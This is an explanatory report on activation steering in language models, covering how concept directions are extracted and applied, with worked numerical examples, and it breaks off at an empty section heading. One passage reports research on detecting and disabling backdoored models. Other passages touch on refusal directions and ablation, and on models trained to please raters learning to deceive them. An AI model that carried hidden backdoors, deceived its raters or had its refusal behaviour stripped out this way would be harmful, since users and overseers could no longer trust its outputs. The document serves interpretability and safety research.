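# Steering language models with concept directions: how it works and how it fails

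## What activation steering is

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the request. While the model is running, a developer adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce its next word. The vector represents a concept such as honesty, refusal or positive sentiment. Adding it should make the output show more of the concept, and subtracting it should make it show less. The model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, don't change, so the original behaviour returns when the developer stops adding the vector.

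*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The vector represented sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they propose. The user's message suggested eating only dessert at every meal. When the researchers added the vector at twice its original length, the model called this a great idea. When they subtracted the same amount, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

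### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last token's resulting vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all language models in use are transformers. In a transformer, every token has its own residual stream, which starts as the token's initial vector. Each layer reads the current vector, performs its computations and adds the result back to the stream (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*). A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

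In this report, an activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. GPT-2-XL, the model used in several early steering experiments, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each residual stream activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 480 activations. Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a steering vector that a developer adds at a middle layer reaches the later layers in the same way as the model's own contributions.

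### Directions and projection

We can picture a list of numbers as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. A unit vector is an arrow of length one, used to represent only a direction. The projection of an activation onto a unit vector measures how far the activation extends in that direction. It is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The projection is positive if the activation points partly along the direction, negative if it points partly against it, and zero if the two are at right angles.

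Suppose that activations had only two entries and that the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) were the direction for positive sentiment. The activation (3, 1) would have a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is how far it extends along the sentiment direction. Adding twice the unit vector would change the activation to (4.2, 2.6) and raise its projection by exactly 2, to 4.6. The part of the activation at right angles to the sentiment direction would stay the same.

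A concept direction is a direction taken to represent a concept, and a steering vector *v* is a concept direction with a length. Steering replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where the developer chooses the steering strength *α*. A negative *α* moves the activation in the opposite direction. A related operation, directional ablation, instead removes the activation's projection onto the concept direction.

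### The linear representation hypothesis

Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that a direction in a model means anything. Steering rests on an assumption about how models store concepts, the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah reduces it to two properties. One is intensity as scaling: a concept that is more strongly present has a longer vector in the same direction. The other is composition as addition: when several concepts are present together, the activation is the sum of their vectors. In symbols,

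*h* ≈ *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + *x*₃*w*₃ + …

where each *w* is the direction of a concept and each *x* is its intensity. The intuition goes back to the vectors that older models assigned to single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen".

If length represents a concept's intensity, a developer can adjust that intensity by changing the steering strength and measure it with the projection. *Beyond Fixed Directions (2026)* states that the projection is expected to rise steadily as the concept becomes more present in the text. If concepts combine by addition, a developer can add honesty to an activation without knowing what else is in it, and the same vector should work for a question about tax law and one about cooking.

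*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all of a model's concepts are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Steering for honesty needs only the weak version, since only honesty has to be a linear direction, and only in the model and at the layer being steered. Evidence for one concept in one model therefore doesn't settle the matter for another concept or a later model. According to Lee and colleagues, a large share of the literature nevertheless uses the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify its methods, including steering. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) defends this practice by arguing that approximate linearity is enough if it is common and stable.

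Even where the hypothesis holds, steering one concept can change others. A space with 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a model has to represent far more concepts than that. The usual explanation, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models (2026)* summarises, is superposition: models represent the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap. Pushing along one direction therefore also changes the projection on any direction that overlaps with it. For example, a vector for politeness may also add a little formality, even if the developer didn't intend it.

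### A short history

By 2019, researchers had found directions in image generators that changed a face's expression. That year, Subramani and colleagues first steered language models with added vectors, as Subramani recounts in the retrospective *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026). They used LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, moved to a small GPT-2 and introduced the term "steering vector" for a learned vector that makes the model output one particular sentence word for word. They also found that the average vector for positive review sentences minus the average for negative ones could flip a sentence's sentiment. In 2023 Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition (ActAdd) in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. Instead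 of learning a vector, ActAdd takes the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it during generation. Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units within attention, towards truthful answers. Later that year *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the broader programme of reading and controlling concepts through a model's overall activation patterns rather than its single neurons or circuits. In December Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference over hundreds of contrast pairs (texts that differ mainly in whether they show the concept) so that the peculiarities of any one pair matter less.

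### What "training-free" means

In the strict sense, a steering method is training-free if it changes none of the model's weights and computes its vector directly from the model's activations, without optimisation. ActAdd and CAA both meet this definition. A training-free method may still need data or tuning.

The data are the example texts. ActAdd can work with two prompts and inference-time intervention with as few as 40 labelled samples, while CAA typically uses hundreds of pairs. *Where Steering Signals Come From (2026)* reports that the success of steering changed substantially with the source of the activations, meaning the texts and the positions in them, even though the vector was applied the same way throughout. The experiments covered three instruction-tuned models and four families of tasks.

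Tuning means searching over layers and strengths, as Turner and colleagues did. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions for each behaviour. The smaller of their two models has 32 layers, so they tested 64 settings per behaviour, and layer 13 and its neighbours worked best. Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for the best strength and advised users to find it by trial and error. This kind of search takes much less compute than training, but it fits the method to a set of test questions, so the chosen setting may work less well on others.

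Activation steering in the strict sense excludes vectors learned by gradient descent. Subramani and colleagues, for example, froze the model's weights, started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step to raise the probability of a target sentence. Inference-time intervention is a borderline case because it trains small linear classifiers, called probes, to choose which attention heads to shift, but the shift itself can be a plain difference between average activations.

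Subramani reports that in the LSTM experiments, a learned vector could make the model reproduce sequences of up to 28 randomly drawn tokens almost perfectly. The model is very unlikely to have had a concept for each of those sequences. Optimisation can find a vector that forces an output whether or not the model has a natural direction for it, whereas a difference between two activations contains only what the model computed from the two texts. Learned vectors are therefore useful as a comparison for how much control a single vector can exert, but less useful as evidence that models store concepts as directions.

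### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Developers could already change a finished model's behaviour by prompting, which puts instructions or examples into the input, or by fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples. Ostermann and colleagues compare the model to a landscape and its processing of a text to a path across it. In this comparison, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way.

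| | What it changes | Access it needs | What it takes to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | The ability to send text | Writing and trying out wordings |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The weights and the means to train them | Training examples and gradient computation |
| Activation steering | Activations during generation | The ability to read and alter activations | Example texts, some runs of the model, a search over layers and strengths |

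The biggest practical difference between steering and prompting is who can use them. A customer with only a text interface to a model can prompt it but cannot steer it. The company that runs the model can steer it, and so can anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open model.

Computing a steering vector takes less time and memory than fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, and less than five minutes on one processor to compute a steering vector. That is at most a quarter of the processor time, not counting the search for a layer to steer. Computing the vector takes only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model from input to output. Training also works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, which takes more time and memory. The vector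 is also small. One for GPT-2-XL has 1,600 entries, compared with the model's 1.5 billion weights, and a developer can switch it on for one request and off for the next.

None of this gives steering an advantage over prompting, which takes even fewer resources and is just as easy to undo. But a prompt's effect depends on its phrasing and on the order of its examples. A developer can also strengthen the wording of an instruction but cannot multiply it by 1.5, as they can with a steering vector. Whether steering controls behaviour better in practice has to be measured. The methods can also be combined, and Panickssery and colleagues applied their vectors on top of both system prompts and fine-tuning.

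### Why people hoped for an alignment control

Much of the interest in activation steering came from AI safety researchers, who want models to be honest and harmless as well as capable. The standard tool in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Li and colleagues objected that this method needs a lot of annotation and computing power, and that a model trained to please raters may learn to deceive them. Using a direction taken from the model's own activations seemed to avoid the need for raters, although someone still has to choose and label the example texts.

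The hope also drew on signs that models contain information that their answers don't reflect. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model, Li and colleagues found a 40% difference between how accurately a probe could separate true from false answers using the activations and how accurately the model itself answered. If the information is already in the activations, steering might bring it into the answers. Turner and colleagues imagined a model trained on the writings of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Such a model might have the machinery for eloquent mathematics, yet no prompt might elicit it, because none of the training text was both eloquent and mathematical. Steering could perhaps activate the two together. This thought experiment is not evidence that real models behave this way, but it explains why some researchers expected steering to produce behaviour that prompts could not.

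Users could also adjust the strength of steering. A user who fears false statements above all could increase truthfulness and accept less helpful answers, while another could decrease it. Zou and colleagues added that the same representations would let people monitor a model's internals for dishonesty or power-seeking, as well as suppress them, without first working out its circuits neuron by neuron.

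Li and colleagues, early proponents of steering, considered their method far from sufficient by itself to make a model answer truthfully, and proposed it as one part of a larger approach. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) still introduces steering as a way to get fine-grained control over a model's output with little compute. But it argues that vectors computed by averaging over contrasting texts pick up unrelated concepts and noise, and that a few tokens dominate the averages.

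## Extracting a concept direction

In most methods for finding a concept direction, a developer runs the model on texts that show the concept and texts that don't, records the activations at one layer and reduces them to a vector. These methods differ in how many texts they need, which tokens' activations they use and how they compute the vector. Two other methods don't start from example texts: one takes the vector from a learned dictionary of features, and the other takes it from the model's own neurons. With any of these methods, the vector can contain something other than the concept.

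### A single contrast pair

ActAdd uses two prompts, *p*₊ with the property and *p*₋ with its opposite or with nothing in particular. In the algorithm of Turner and colleagues, the developer pads the shorter prompt at its end until both have the same number of tokens. The developer then runs the model on each prompt, records the activations that enter one chosen layer and subtracts them position by position:

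*v*ₜ = *h*ₜ(*p*₊) − *h*ₜ(*p*₋)

Here *t* is the token position, so the result is a short sequence of vectors, one per position. The developer adds this sequence to the activations of an equally long stretch of the user's prompt. For a vector about weddings in GPT-2-XL, *p*₊ was the word "weddings", *p*₋ was a space and the layer was 16.

With only two prompts, incidental differences between them don't average out. Another of their pairs was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The second sentence has two extra words, so from the second word onwards the subtraction pairs different words, such as "talk" with "do" and "about" with "not". The vector therefore contains negation and the identities of particular words. It still made the model write about a wedding episode of a show in response to a prompt unrelated to weddings. A crude pair can work,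 but two prompts aren't enough to tell which part of the difference caused the effect.

### The difference of means

CAA repeats the subtraction over many pairs of texts and averages the results. Panickssery and colleagues built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both texts in a pair contain the same question and the same two options, but one ends with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the letter of the option that doesn't. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), CAA takes the activations for each subtraction from the last token at one layer.

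*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻) = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

The second equality holds because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, *μ*₊ and *μ*₋. A developer can therefore use the same formula on two unpaired groups of texts. Pairing still helps because, when both texts in a pair contain the same question, anything the question adds equally to both activations cancels exactly.

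In an invented example with three coordinates, two texts with the concept give the activations (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two texts without it give (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2). The averages are (4, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 1, 0). The first coordinate represents the concept. The second represents a formatting habit, such as bullet points, that happens to appear in every text with the concept and in none of the others. Steering with this vector therefore adds one unit of formatting for every three units of the concept. The third coordinate varies more than the second, but it takes the same values in both groups, so it cancels.

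More texts of the same kind wouldn't help. A thousand positive texts with bullet points and a thousand negative texts without them would still give 1 in the second coordinate. If half of the positive texts had no bullet points, the leak would fall to 0.5, and if the negative texts had as many bullet points as the positive ones, it would disappear. The main weakness of the difference of means is that averaging removes only the incidental features that vary from text to text, so any that a whole group shares remain.

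### The first principal component

Representation engineering also starts from paired differences but doesn't average them. For a concept such as honesty, Zou and colleagues place each text in a template that asks the model to consider the amount of honesty in the text and ends just before the model would state the amount. For a behaviour such as lying, they write two versions of an instruction, one that requires the behaviour and a reference version that doesn't. The texts for the first template need no labels, and the model can generate them itself. They see this as an advantage because it keeps annotators' biases out of the data.

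The reading vector is the first principal component of the differences *dᵢ* between pairs of activations. This is the unit vector *u* along which the differences vary the most:

*u* = the unit vector that maximises Σ (*u* · (*dᵢ* − *d̄*))²

where *d̄* is the average difference. The calculation gives a direction without a sign, since *u* and −*u* have the same score, so someone has to check a few known examples to see which end means "more honest". It also gives no length, since *u* always has length one.

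This method can fail because the largest variation may not come from the concept. Suppose we pair the four texts from the example differently, subtracting (1, 0, 2) from (4, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) from (4, 1, 2). The differences are (3, 1, −2) and (3, 1, 2). Their average is still (3, 1, 0), but the formula subtracts that average first, leaving (0, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 2). The first principal component then points along the third coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept.

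Reversing the order of subtraction in half of the pairs solves this problem. The differences become (3, 1, −2) and (−3, −1, −2), and the component points along (3, 1, 0). But with many pairs, a large enough irrelevant variation could still determine the component's direction. The squared length of (3, 1, 0) is 10, so a third coordinate that differed by 4 within each pair would outweigh it, because 4 squared is 16. The formatting habit ends up in the vector under either method.

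### Probes on attention heads

Inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, looks for the concept in the outputs of individual attention heads. It needs texts with labels, in their case questions with true and false answers. For each head, they trained a probe to estimate the probability that an answer is true from the head's output *x*:

*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*·*x*))

Training each probe finds its weights *θ*. The method then measures each probe's accuracy on held-out answers and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. The direction for a selected head can be another difference of means, true answers minus false ones. This produces one short vector for each selected head, instead of one long vector for the residual stream.

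When a developer selects the best of many heads by probe accuracy, some heads can score well by chance. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so training one probe per head gives 1,024 probes. If every probe guessed at random on 50 held-out answers, half of them true, the best would probably still get about 70% right. A developer who uses a small validation set can therefore select heads that contain no information about truth, and should check the selected heads on another set of answers.

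### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. From an activation *h*, it first computes an intensity *fᵢ* for every entry in the dictionary, and most of these are zero. It then approximates the activation as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

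where *b* is a constant vector and each *d* is the direction of one entry, or feature. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the intensities, which keeps the number of active features small. The sum has the same form as the one in the linear representation hypothesis, except that the directions come from training and nobody has said in advance what they should represent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

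To steer with a feature, a developer uses its direction *d* as the steering vector. To choose the feature, the developer can read the passages that activate each candidate most strongly and the tokens that its direction makes more likely, or run the model on example texts and keep the features that activate consistently. Training the autoencoder requires no labels, but it does require a great many activations and a separate training run, so the method is worthwhile only if someone has already trained one for the model or plans to use it for many concepts. The dictionary may also contain several similar features for a concept, or none that matches it well. Akar notes that this kind of steering is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage over simpler methods in comparable settings.

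### The output vectors of single neurons

A language model's weights already contain a large collection of candidate steering vectors. The feed-forward network in each layer consists of neurons. For each token, neuron *i* computes a number *aᵢ* and adds that number times a fixed vector *wᵢ* to the residual stream:

feed-forward output = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *a*₃*w*₃ + …

The number depends on the context, but the vector is a fixed column of the weights. A neuron is therefore a steering vector that the model applies at varying strength. A developer who wants to use *wᵢ* only has to copy it from the weights.

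Researchers had mostly moved away from single neurons, partly because the same neuron often activates on unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the token "John" in both cases.

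In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. They based the choice on the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of those passages, and a readout of what the neuron's vector contributes to the output. The chosen vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did, without needing examples or training.

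Finding the right neuron and choosing the right sign are both difficult. The automated description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John, so a search through such descriptions would miss it. The neuron's activation is also negative whenever it has a real effect, so the model adds −*w*, and a developer who added +*w* would push the model away from "John". A concept spread over many neurons has no single output vector to copy. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

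### Answer letters, length and topic

The formatting habit in the example is one case of a general rule. If an activation is a sum of concept directions *w*ₖ with intensities *x*ₖ, as the linear representation hypothesis has it, then the difference of means is

*μ*₊ − *μ*₋ = Σ (*x̄*ₖ⁺ − *x̄*ₖ⁻) *w*ₖ

where *x̄*ₖ⁺ and *x̄*ₖ⁻ are the average intensities of concept *k* in the two groups. Every property whose average differs between the groups enters the vector, in proportion to that difference. The developer's label for the groups plays no part in the formula.

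In multiple-choice data, the activation is recorded at the answer letter, so the steering vector can pick up a preference for one letter along with the behaviour. Suppose the answer with the behaviour is A in 70% of the pairs and B in the other 30%. The average then contains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the difference between the activations for "A" and "B". This part of the vector favours A, so the vector would seem to work on a test with the same imbalance. The letter difference cancels if each letter marks the behaviour in half of the pairs.

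Length is harder to control. Honest answers may be longer than dishonest ones because they include qualifications. An average over all the tokens in the honest answers then includes more tokens from late in an answer, so the vector may represent length and hedging as well as honesty. Cutting both answers to the same length reduces the effect of length but doesn't remove the hedging.

If the two groups of prompts aren't paired by topic, the extracted direction can include topic as well as the intended concept. For example, a common way to build a refusal vector is to subtract activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones. If the harmful requests are mostly about weapons and hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking and travel, the vector will include those subjects. The harmless group should therefore include harmless questions about weapons and hacking.

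### The choice of source text and token position

Even with a well-balanced set of texts, researchers must choose which part of each text to record. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026) varied only this choice. It steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards 11 everyday subjects, such as cats and coffee; seven styles or moods, such as writing with many emoji; refusal; and readable nonsense. Another model judged the steered models' answers to unrelated questions, counting an answer as a success only if it showed the target and was still normal, readable text.

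The experiment compared three kinds of source text. For the emoji target, the prompt-only text contains a question and an instruction to use many emoji, the answer-only text contains only an emoji-filled reply, and the third kind contains both the prompt and the reply. For each kind, the recorded activation was either that of the last token or the average over all tokens. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models and the four families of targets.

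| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The texts that visibly contain the behaviour did worst when used alone. The best source was the last token of a prompt with no answer, just before the model begins its reply. The researchers conclude that a useful activation reflects what the model is about to write more than what the text already contains. Adding worked examples to the instruction and stopping the last one just before the target word improved the results further in all three models.

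To explain the 42.6% for prompts with answers, the researchers suggest that an answer in a particular style also contains tokens at which the model is preparing to continue in that style, so the average picks up some of the same signal. To check this, they computed a direction from activations just before the behaviour and removed it from the vectors built from prompts and answers. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, for example from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma. They also tried 16 tasks that a single word completes, such as giving the opposite of "big". After "small", the model has nothing left to prepare, and vectors from texts that included the answer steered far worse than vectors from just before it.

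Recording at the last token of a prompt adds another source of contamination, because the activation there also reflects the question and the chat format, whatever the target is. The researchers measured this by removing the instruction and the examples and keeping only the end of the prompt. The activations with and without the target context had cosine similarities of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, where 1 means the same direction. To correct for this, they used tail subtraction, which subtracts the activation for the bare ending from the activation for the full prompt. For vectors that they computed by averaging, success rose from 60.1% with ordinary contrast pairs to 86.3% with tail subtraction in Gemma, from 58.4% to 72.5% in Qwen and from 34.8% to 54.6% in Llama.

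These percentages are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer who fixes the settings in advance should expect lower ones. The ranking seems more reliable, because the prompt-based sources still beat the average over answers when the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested on another. The results don't directly show where CAA would rank, because its multiple-choice texts end in a letter, while the source texts with answers ended in full replies.

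Other work also suggests that the choice of source text matters. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, analysed how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to get stuck in loops. Astra wrote short synthetic texts with and without repetition and computed a direction from them, which worked substantially better than a direction from Qwen's own outputs. This may be because short texts written for the purpose can differ in little besides the repetition. The best token position may also differ between models, because chat models surround the user's message with marker tokens and, as Akar points out, the number of these tokens varies.

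The texts used to extract a vector can determine which version of a concept it captures. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine extraction methods in four open-weight models, using sources that included task instructions, the models' own decisions and descriptions of personality. The directions that changed the models' self-reported willingness to take risks were largely separate from those that changed how much risk they took in a task. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore have little effect on its choices.

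### Separating two classes and changing behaviour

A direction can separate texts with a concept from texts without it, yet adding the direction to a model's activations may not produce the concept. In the invented example, the second coordinate is 1 in every positive text and 0 in every negative text, so a classifier using only this coordinate would label every text correctly. But increasing it would produce more bullet points without producing more of the concept.

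A classifier can even give such a coordinate more weight than the concept. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed within each group, with the same variances in both groups, the best linear classifier weights each coordinate by the gap between the group averages divided by the variance within the groups. Suppose that in a larger sample, the concept coordinate has a gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, and the formatting coordinate has a gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their weights are 3/9, or about 0.33, and 1/0.01, or 100. Formatting gets 300 times the weight of the concept because it varies much less within each group. The difference of means would still be (3, 1) in these two coordinates, which is one reason to prefer it to a probe's weights as a steering vector.

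A vector's effect also depends on the later layers. If adding a small vector *v* to an activation changes some behaviour by *g* · *v*, where *g* measures how sensitive the behaviour is to each coordinate, then a vector at right angles to *g* has no effect on that behaviour, however well it separates the texts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 gives an example with two features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Both are active when the model is asked for the colour of grass, respond most strongly to similar passages, and promote tokens related to green. Suppressing the first changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second changes nothing. The second feature connects to later features for writing colours as numeric codes, and suppressing it does change the answer when the question asks for the hex code of green.

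The same researchers tested how well such features can be told apart in advance. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 with only the passages that activate each feature, and 0.355 with the tokens and later features that each one promotes added. So the passages usually used to describe a feature are little better than chance for picking the one to steer with, and adding what each feature promotes helps only somewhat.

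Work on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on, shows the same gap in whole models. An April 2024 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that simple probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to behave dangerously. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the six questions in that work and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along it. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. The team didn't steer the models in which the original probes had succeeded, so the comparison is only suggestive.

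Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether a direction has a single meaning. Hewitt used gradient descent to find one direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third. One objection is that learned vectors need not match a model's natural directions. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that vectors learned by gradient descent steer better. The experiments show that a direction's effect at one strength doesn't guarantee its effect at another. They don't show that an averaged honesty vector changes its meaning with its length, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

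## Applying the direction during generation

A developer can add a steering vector to an activation, remove the vector's direction from the activation, or rotate the activation towards it. They can do this at every token or only when the activation passes some test. They also have to choose a layer, the token positions and a strength, and a poor choice of any of these can make a good vector useless.

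### Addition and directional ablation

Addition replaces the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Directional ablation uses a unit vector *r* and subtracts the activation's projection onto it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r*

If *h* = (2, 1) and *r* = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of *h* onto *r* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2*r*, which is (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6), an activation at right angles to *r*. Adding 3*r* to *h* instead gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5.

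Addition changes every activation's projection by the same amount, so it would take a projection of −2 to 1, whereas ablation sets every projection to zero, raising some and lowering others. Repeating ablation at the same layer has no further effect, but a second addition shifts the activation again. Ablation also has no strength to tune. However, a projection of zero isn't always neutral. If the average projection on ordinary text is 4, ablation moves the projection well below its normal value. A developer can choose another target value *t* by adding (*t* − *r* · *h*) *r*. With *t* = 5, this gives (3.8, 3.4) again, but it would not change an activation that already had a projection of 5.

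### Rotation

Addition also changes the activation's length. In the example the length grows from √5, or about 2.24, to about 5.10. Rotation avoids this by turning the activation within a plane. One axis of the plane, *b*₁, is the concept direction, and the other, *b*₂, is a unit vector at right angles to it. In the formula of Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, *p* is the part of the activation that lies in the plane and |*p*| is its length:

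*h*′ = *h* − *p* + |*p*| (cos *θ* *b*₁ + sin *θ* *b*₂)

In our example *b*₁ is *r*, and we can take (0.8, −0.6) as *b*₂, so *h* is 2*b*₁ + 1*b*₂. At an angle of 0°, the result points along *r* and is about (1.34, 1.79). Its projection is 2.24, the highest any angle can produce. At 90° the result is about (1.79, −1.34). Its projection is zero, as after ablation, but its length is still 2.24, while ablation reduces the length to 1.

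This formula turns every activation *to* the angle *θ*. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) instead turn it *by* *θ*, so that 0° leaves it unchanged. They argue that the earlier formula fails to preserve the activation's length, but as written it does, since the new part in the plane is exactly as long as the part it replaces. The formula discards the direction in which the activation originally pointed within the plane, so an activation of −2*b*₁ + 1*b*₂ would end up in the same place as ours.

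That loss may matter for behaviours that come in degrees. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested Vu and Nguyen's rotation on sycophancy at a single layer, over angles from −90° to 150°, and reports an average effect of only 2.2 percentage points. It attributes the weak result to the fixed angle, which suits a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal better than one that ranges between sycophancy and honesty.

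Dang and Ngo compared the methods on eight models by measuring perplexity every 10° around the circle. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Their own method never crossed the threshold they set for broken text, while two versions of the earlier rotation often did, especially in small models. However, their method also steers fewer layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the rotation formula.

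### Conditional steering

A fixed addition affects requests that need no correction as much as those that do. Conditional steering first tests the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv* if *c* · *h* > *τ*, and *h*′ = *h* otherwise

Here *c* is the direction used for the test and *τ* is a threshold. The test direction can differ from the steering vector. For instance, *c* might represent medical questions and *v* caution, so that the model becomes more cautious only about medicine. If *c* were *r* and *τ* were 1.5, (2, 1) would pass the test because its projection is 2, but not (0.5, 0.5), whose projection is only 0.7. Errors in the test cause errors in steering, such as leaving a medical question unsteered or steering a cookery question at full strength.

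The strength can also vary smoothly with the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + (*s* · *h*) *u*

where *u* is the direction of the push and *s* determines its size. Directional ablation is the special case in which *u* is *r* and *s* is −*r*. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* used a toy classification task to show that a fixed vector can be insufficient where a shift that depends linearly on the activation works. It is easy to see how this can happen. No single shift can move both a projection of −2 and a projection of 2 to zero. The more flexible method needed more data on easy tasks, where a fixed vector was enough.

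### Choosing the layer

At an early layer the model may not have computed the concept yet, and at a late layer few computations remain for steering to affect. Dang and Ngo tracked the projections of harmful and harmless prompts onto a refusal-related direction through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the early layers, the projections of the two groups overlapped near zero. In the middle layers, they were positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones, and this separation weakened towards the output.

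They turned this into a rule of steering only the layers where the two groups' average projections have opposite signs. The rule needs no search over steered outputs, but it depends on where zero lies. It excludes a layer with averages of 5 and 1 but selects one with averages of 0.1 and −0.1, even though those are much closer together. Most developers still search through candidates. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* describes the usual practice as computing a candidate vector for every layer and token position, then choosing one by its visible effect or by its similarity to the other candidates.

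Steering several layers at once is harder because a change at layer 10 alters the activations that reach layer 11. A layer 11 vector computed from the unsteered model may then correct a difference that no longer exists. The solution is to compute the vectors in layer order, applying the earlier ones while measuring each new one.

Even then, some of the difference can remain. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary steering to a proportional controller, which corrects an error by a fixed multiple of its current size. If each layer removes half of the remaining gap between the steered and target activations, but the model's own processing adds 1 back, the gap settles at 2 instead of zero, because half of 2 is exactly the 1 that is added. A stronger correction leaves a smaller gap, but if it removes more than the whole gap, the activation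 overshoots and swings from one side of the target to the other.

The team therefore added two terms from control engineering. An integral term adds up the errors from earlier layers, so a small persistent gap eventually produces a large correction. A derivative term responds to how fast the error changes and reduces overshoot. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and in an untrained 150-layer network, the proportional method left a lasting error. Adding the integral term removed this error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. These measurements track activations, so they show that the correction reached its target inside the model, but whether the text also improves depends on whether the target was the right one.

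### Choosing the token positions

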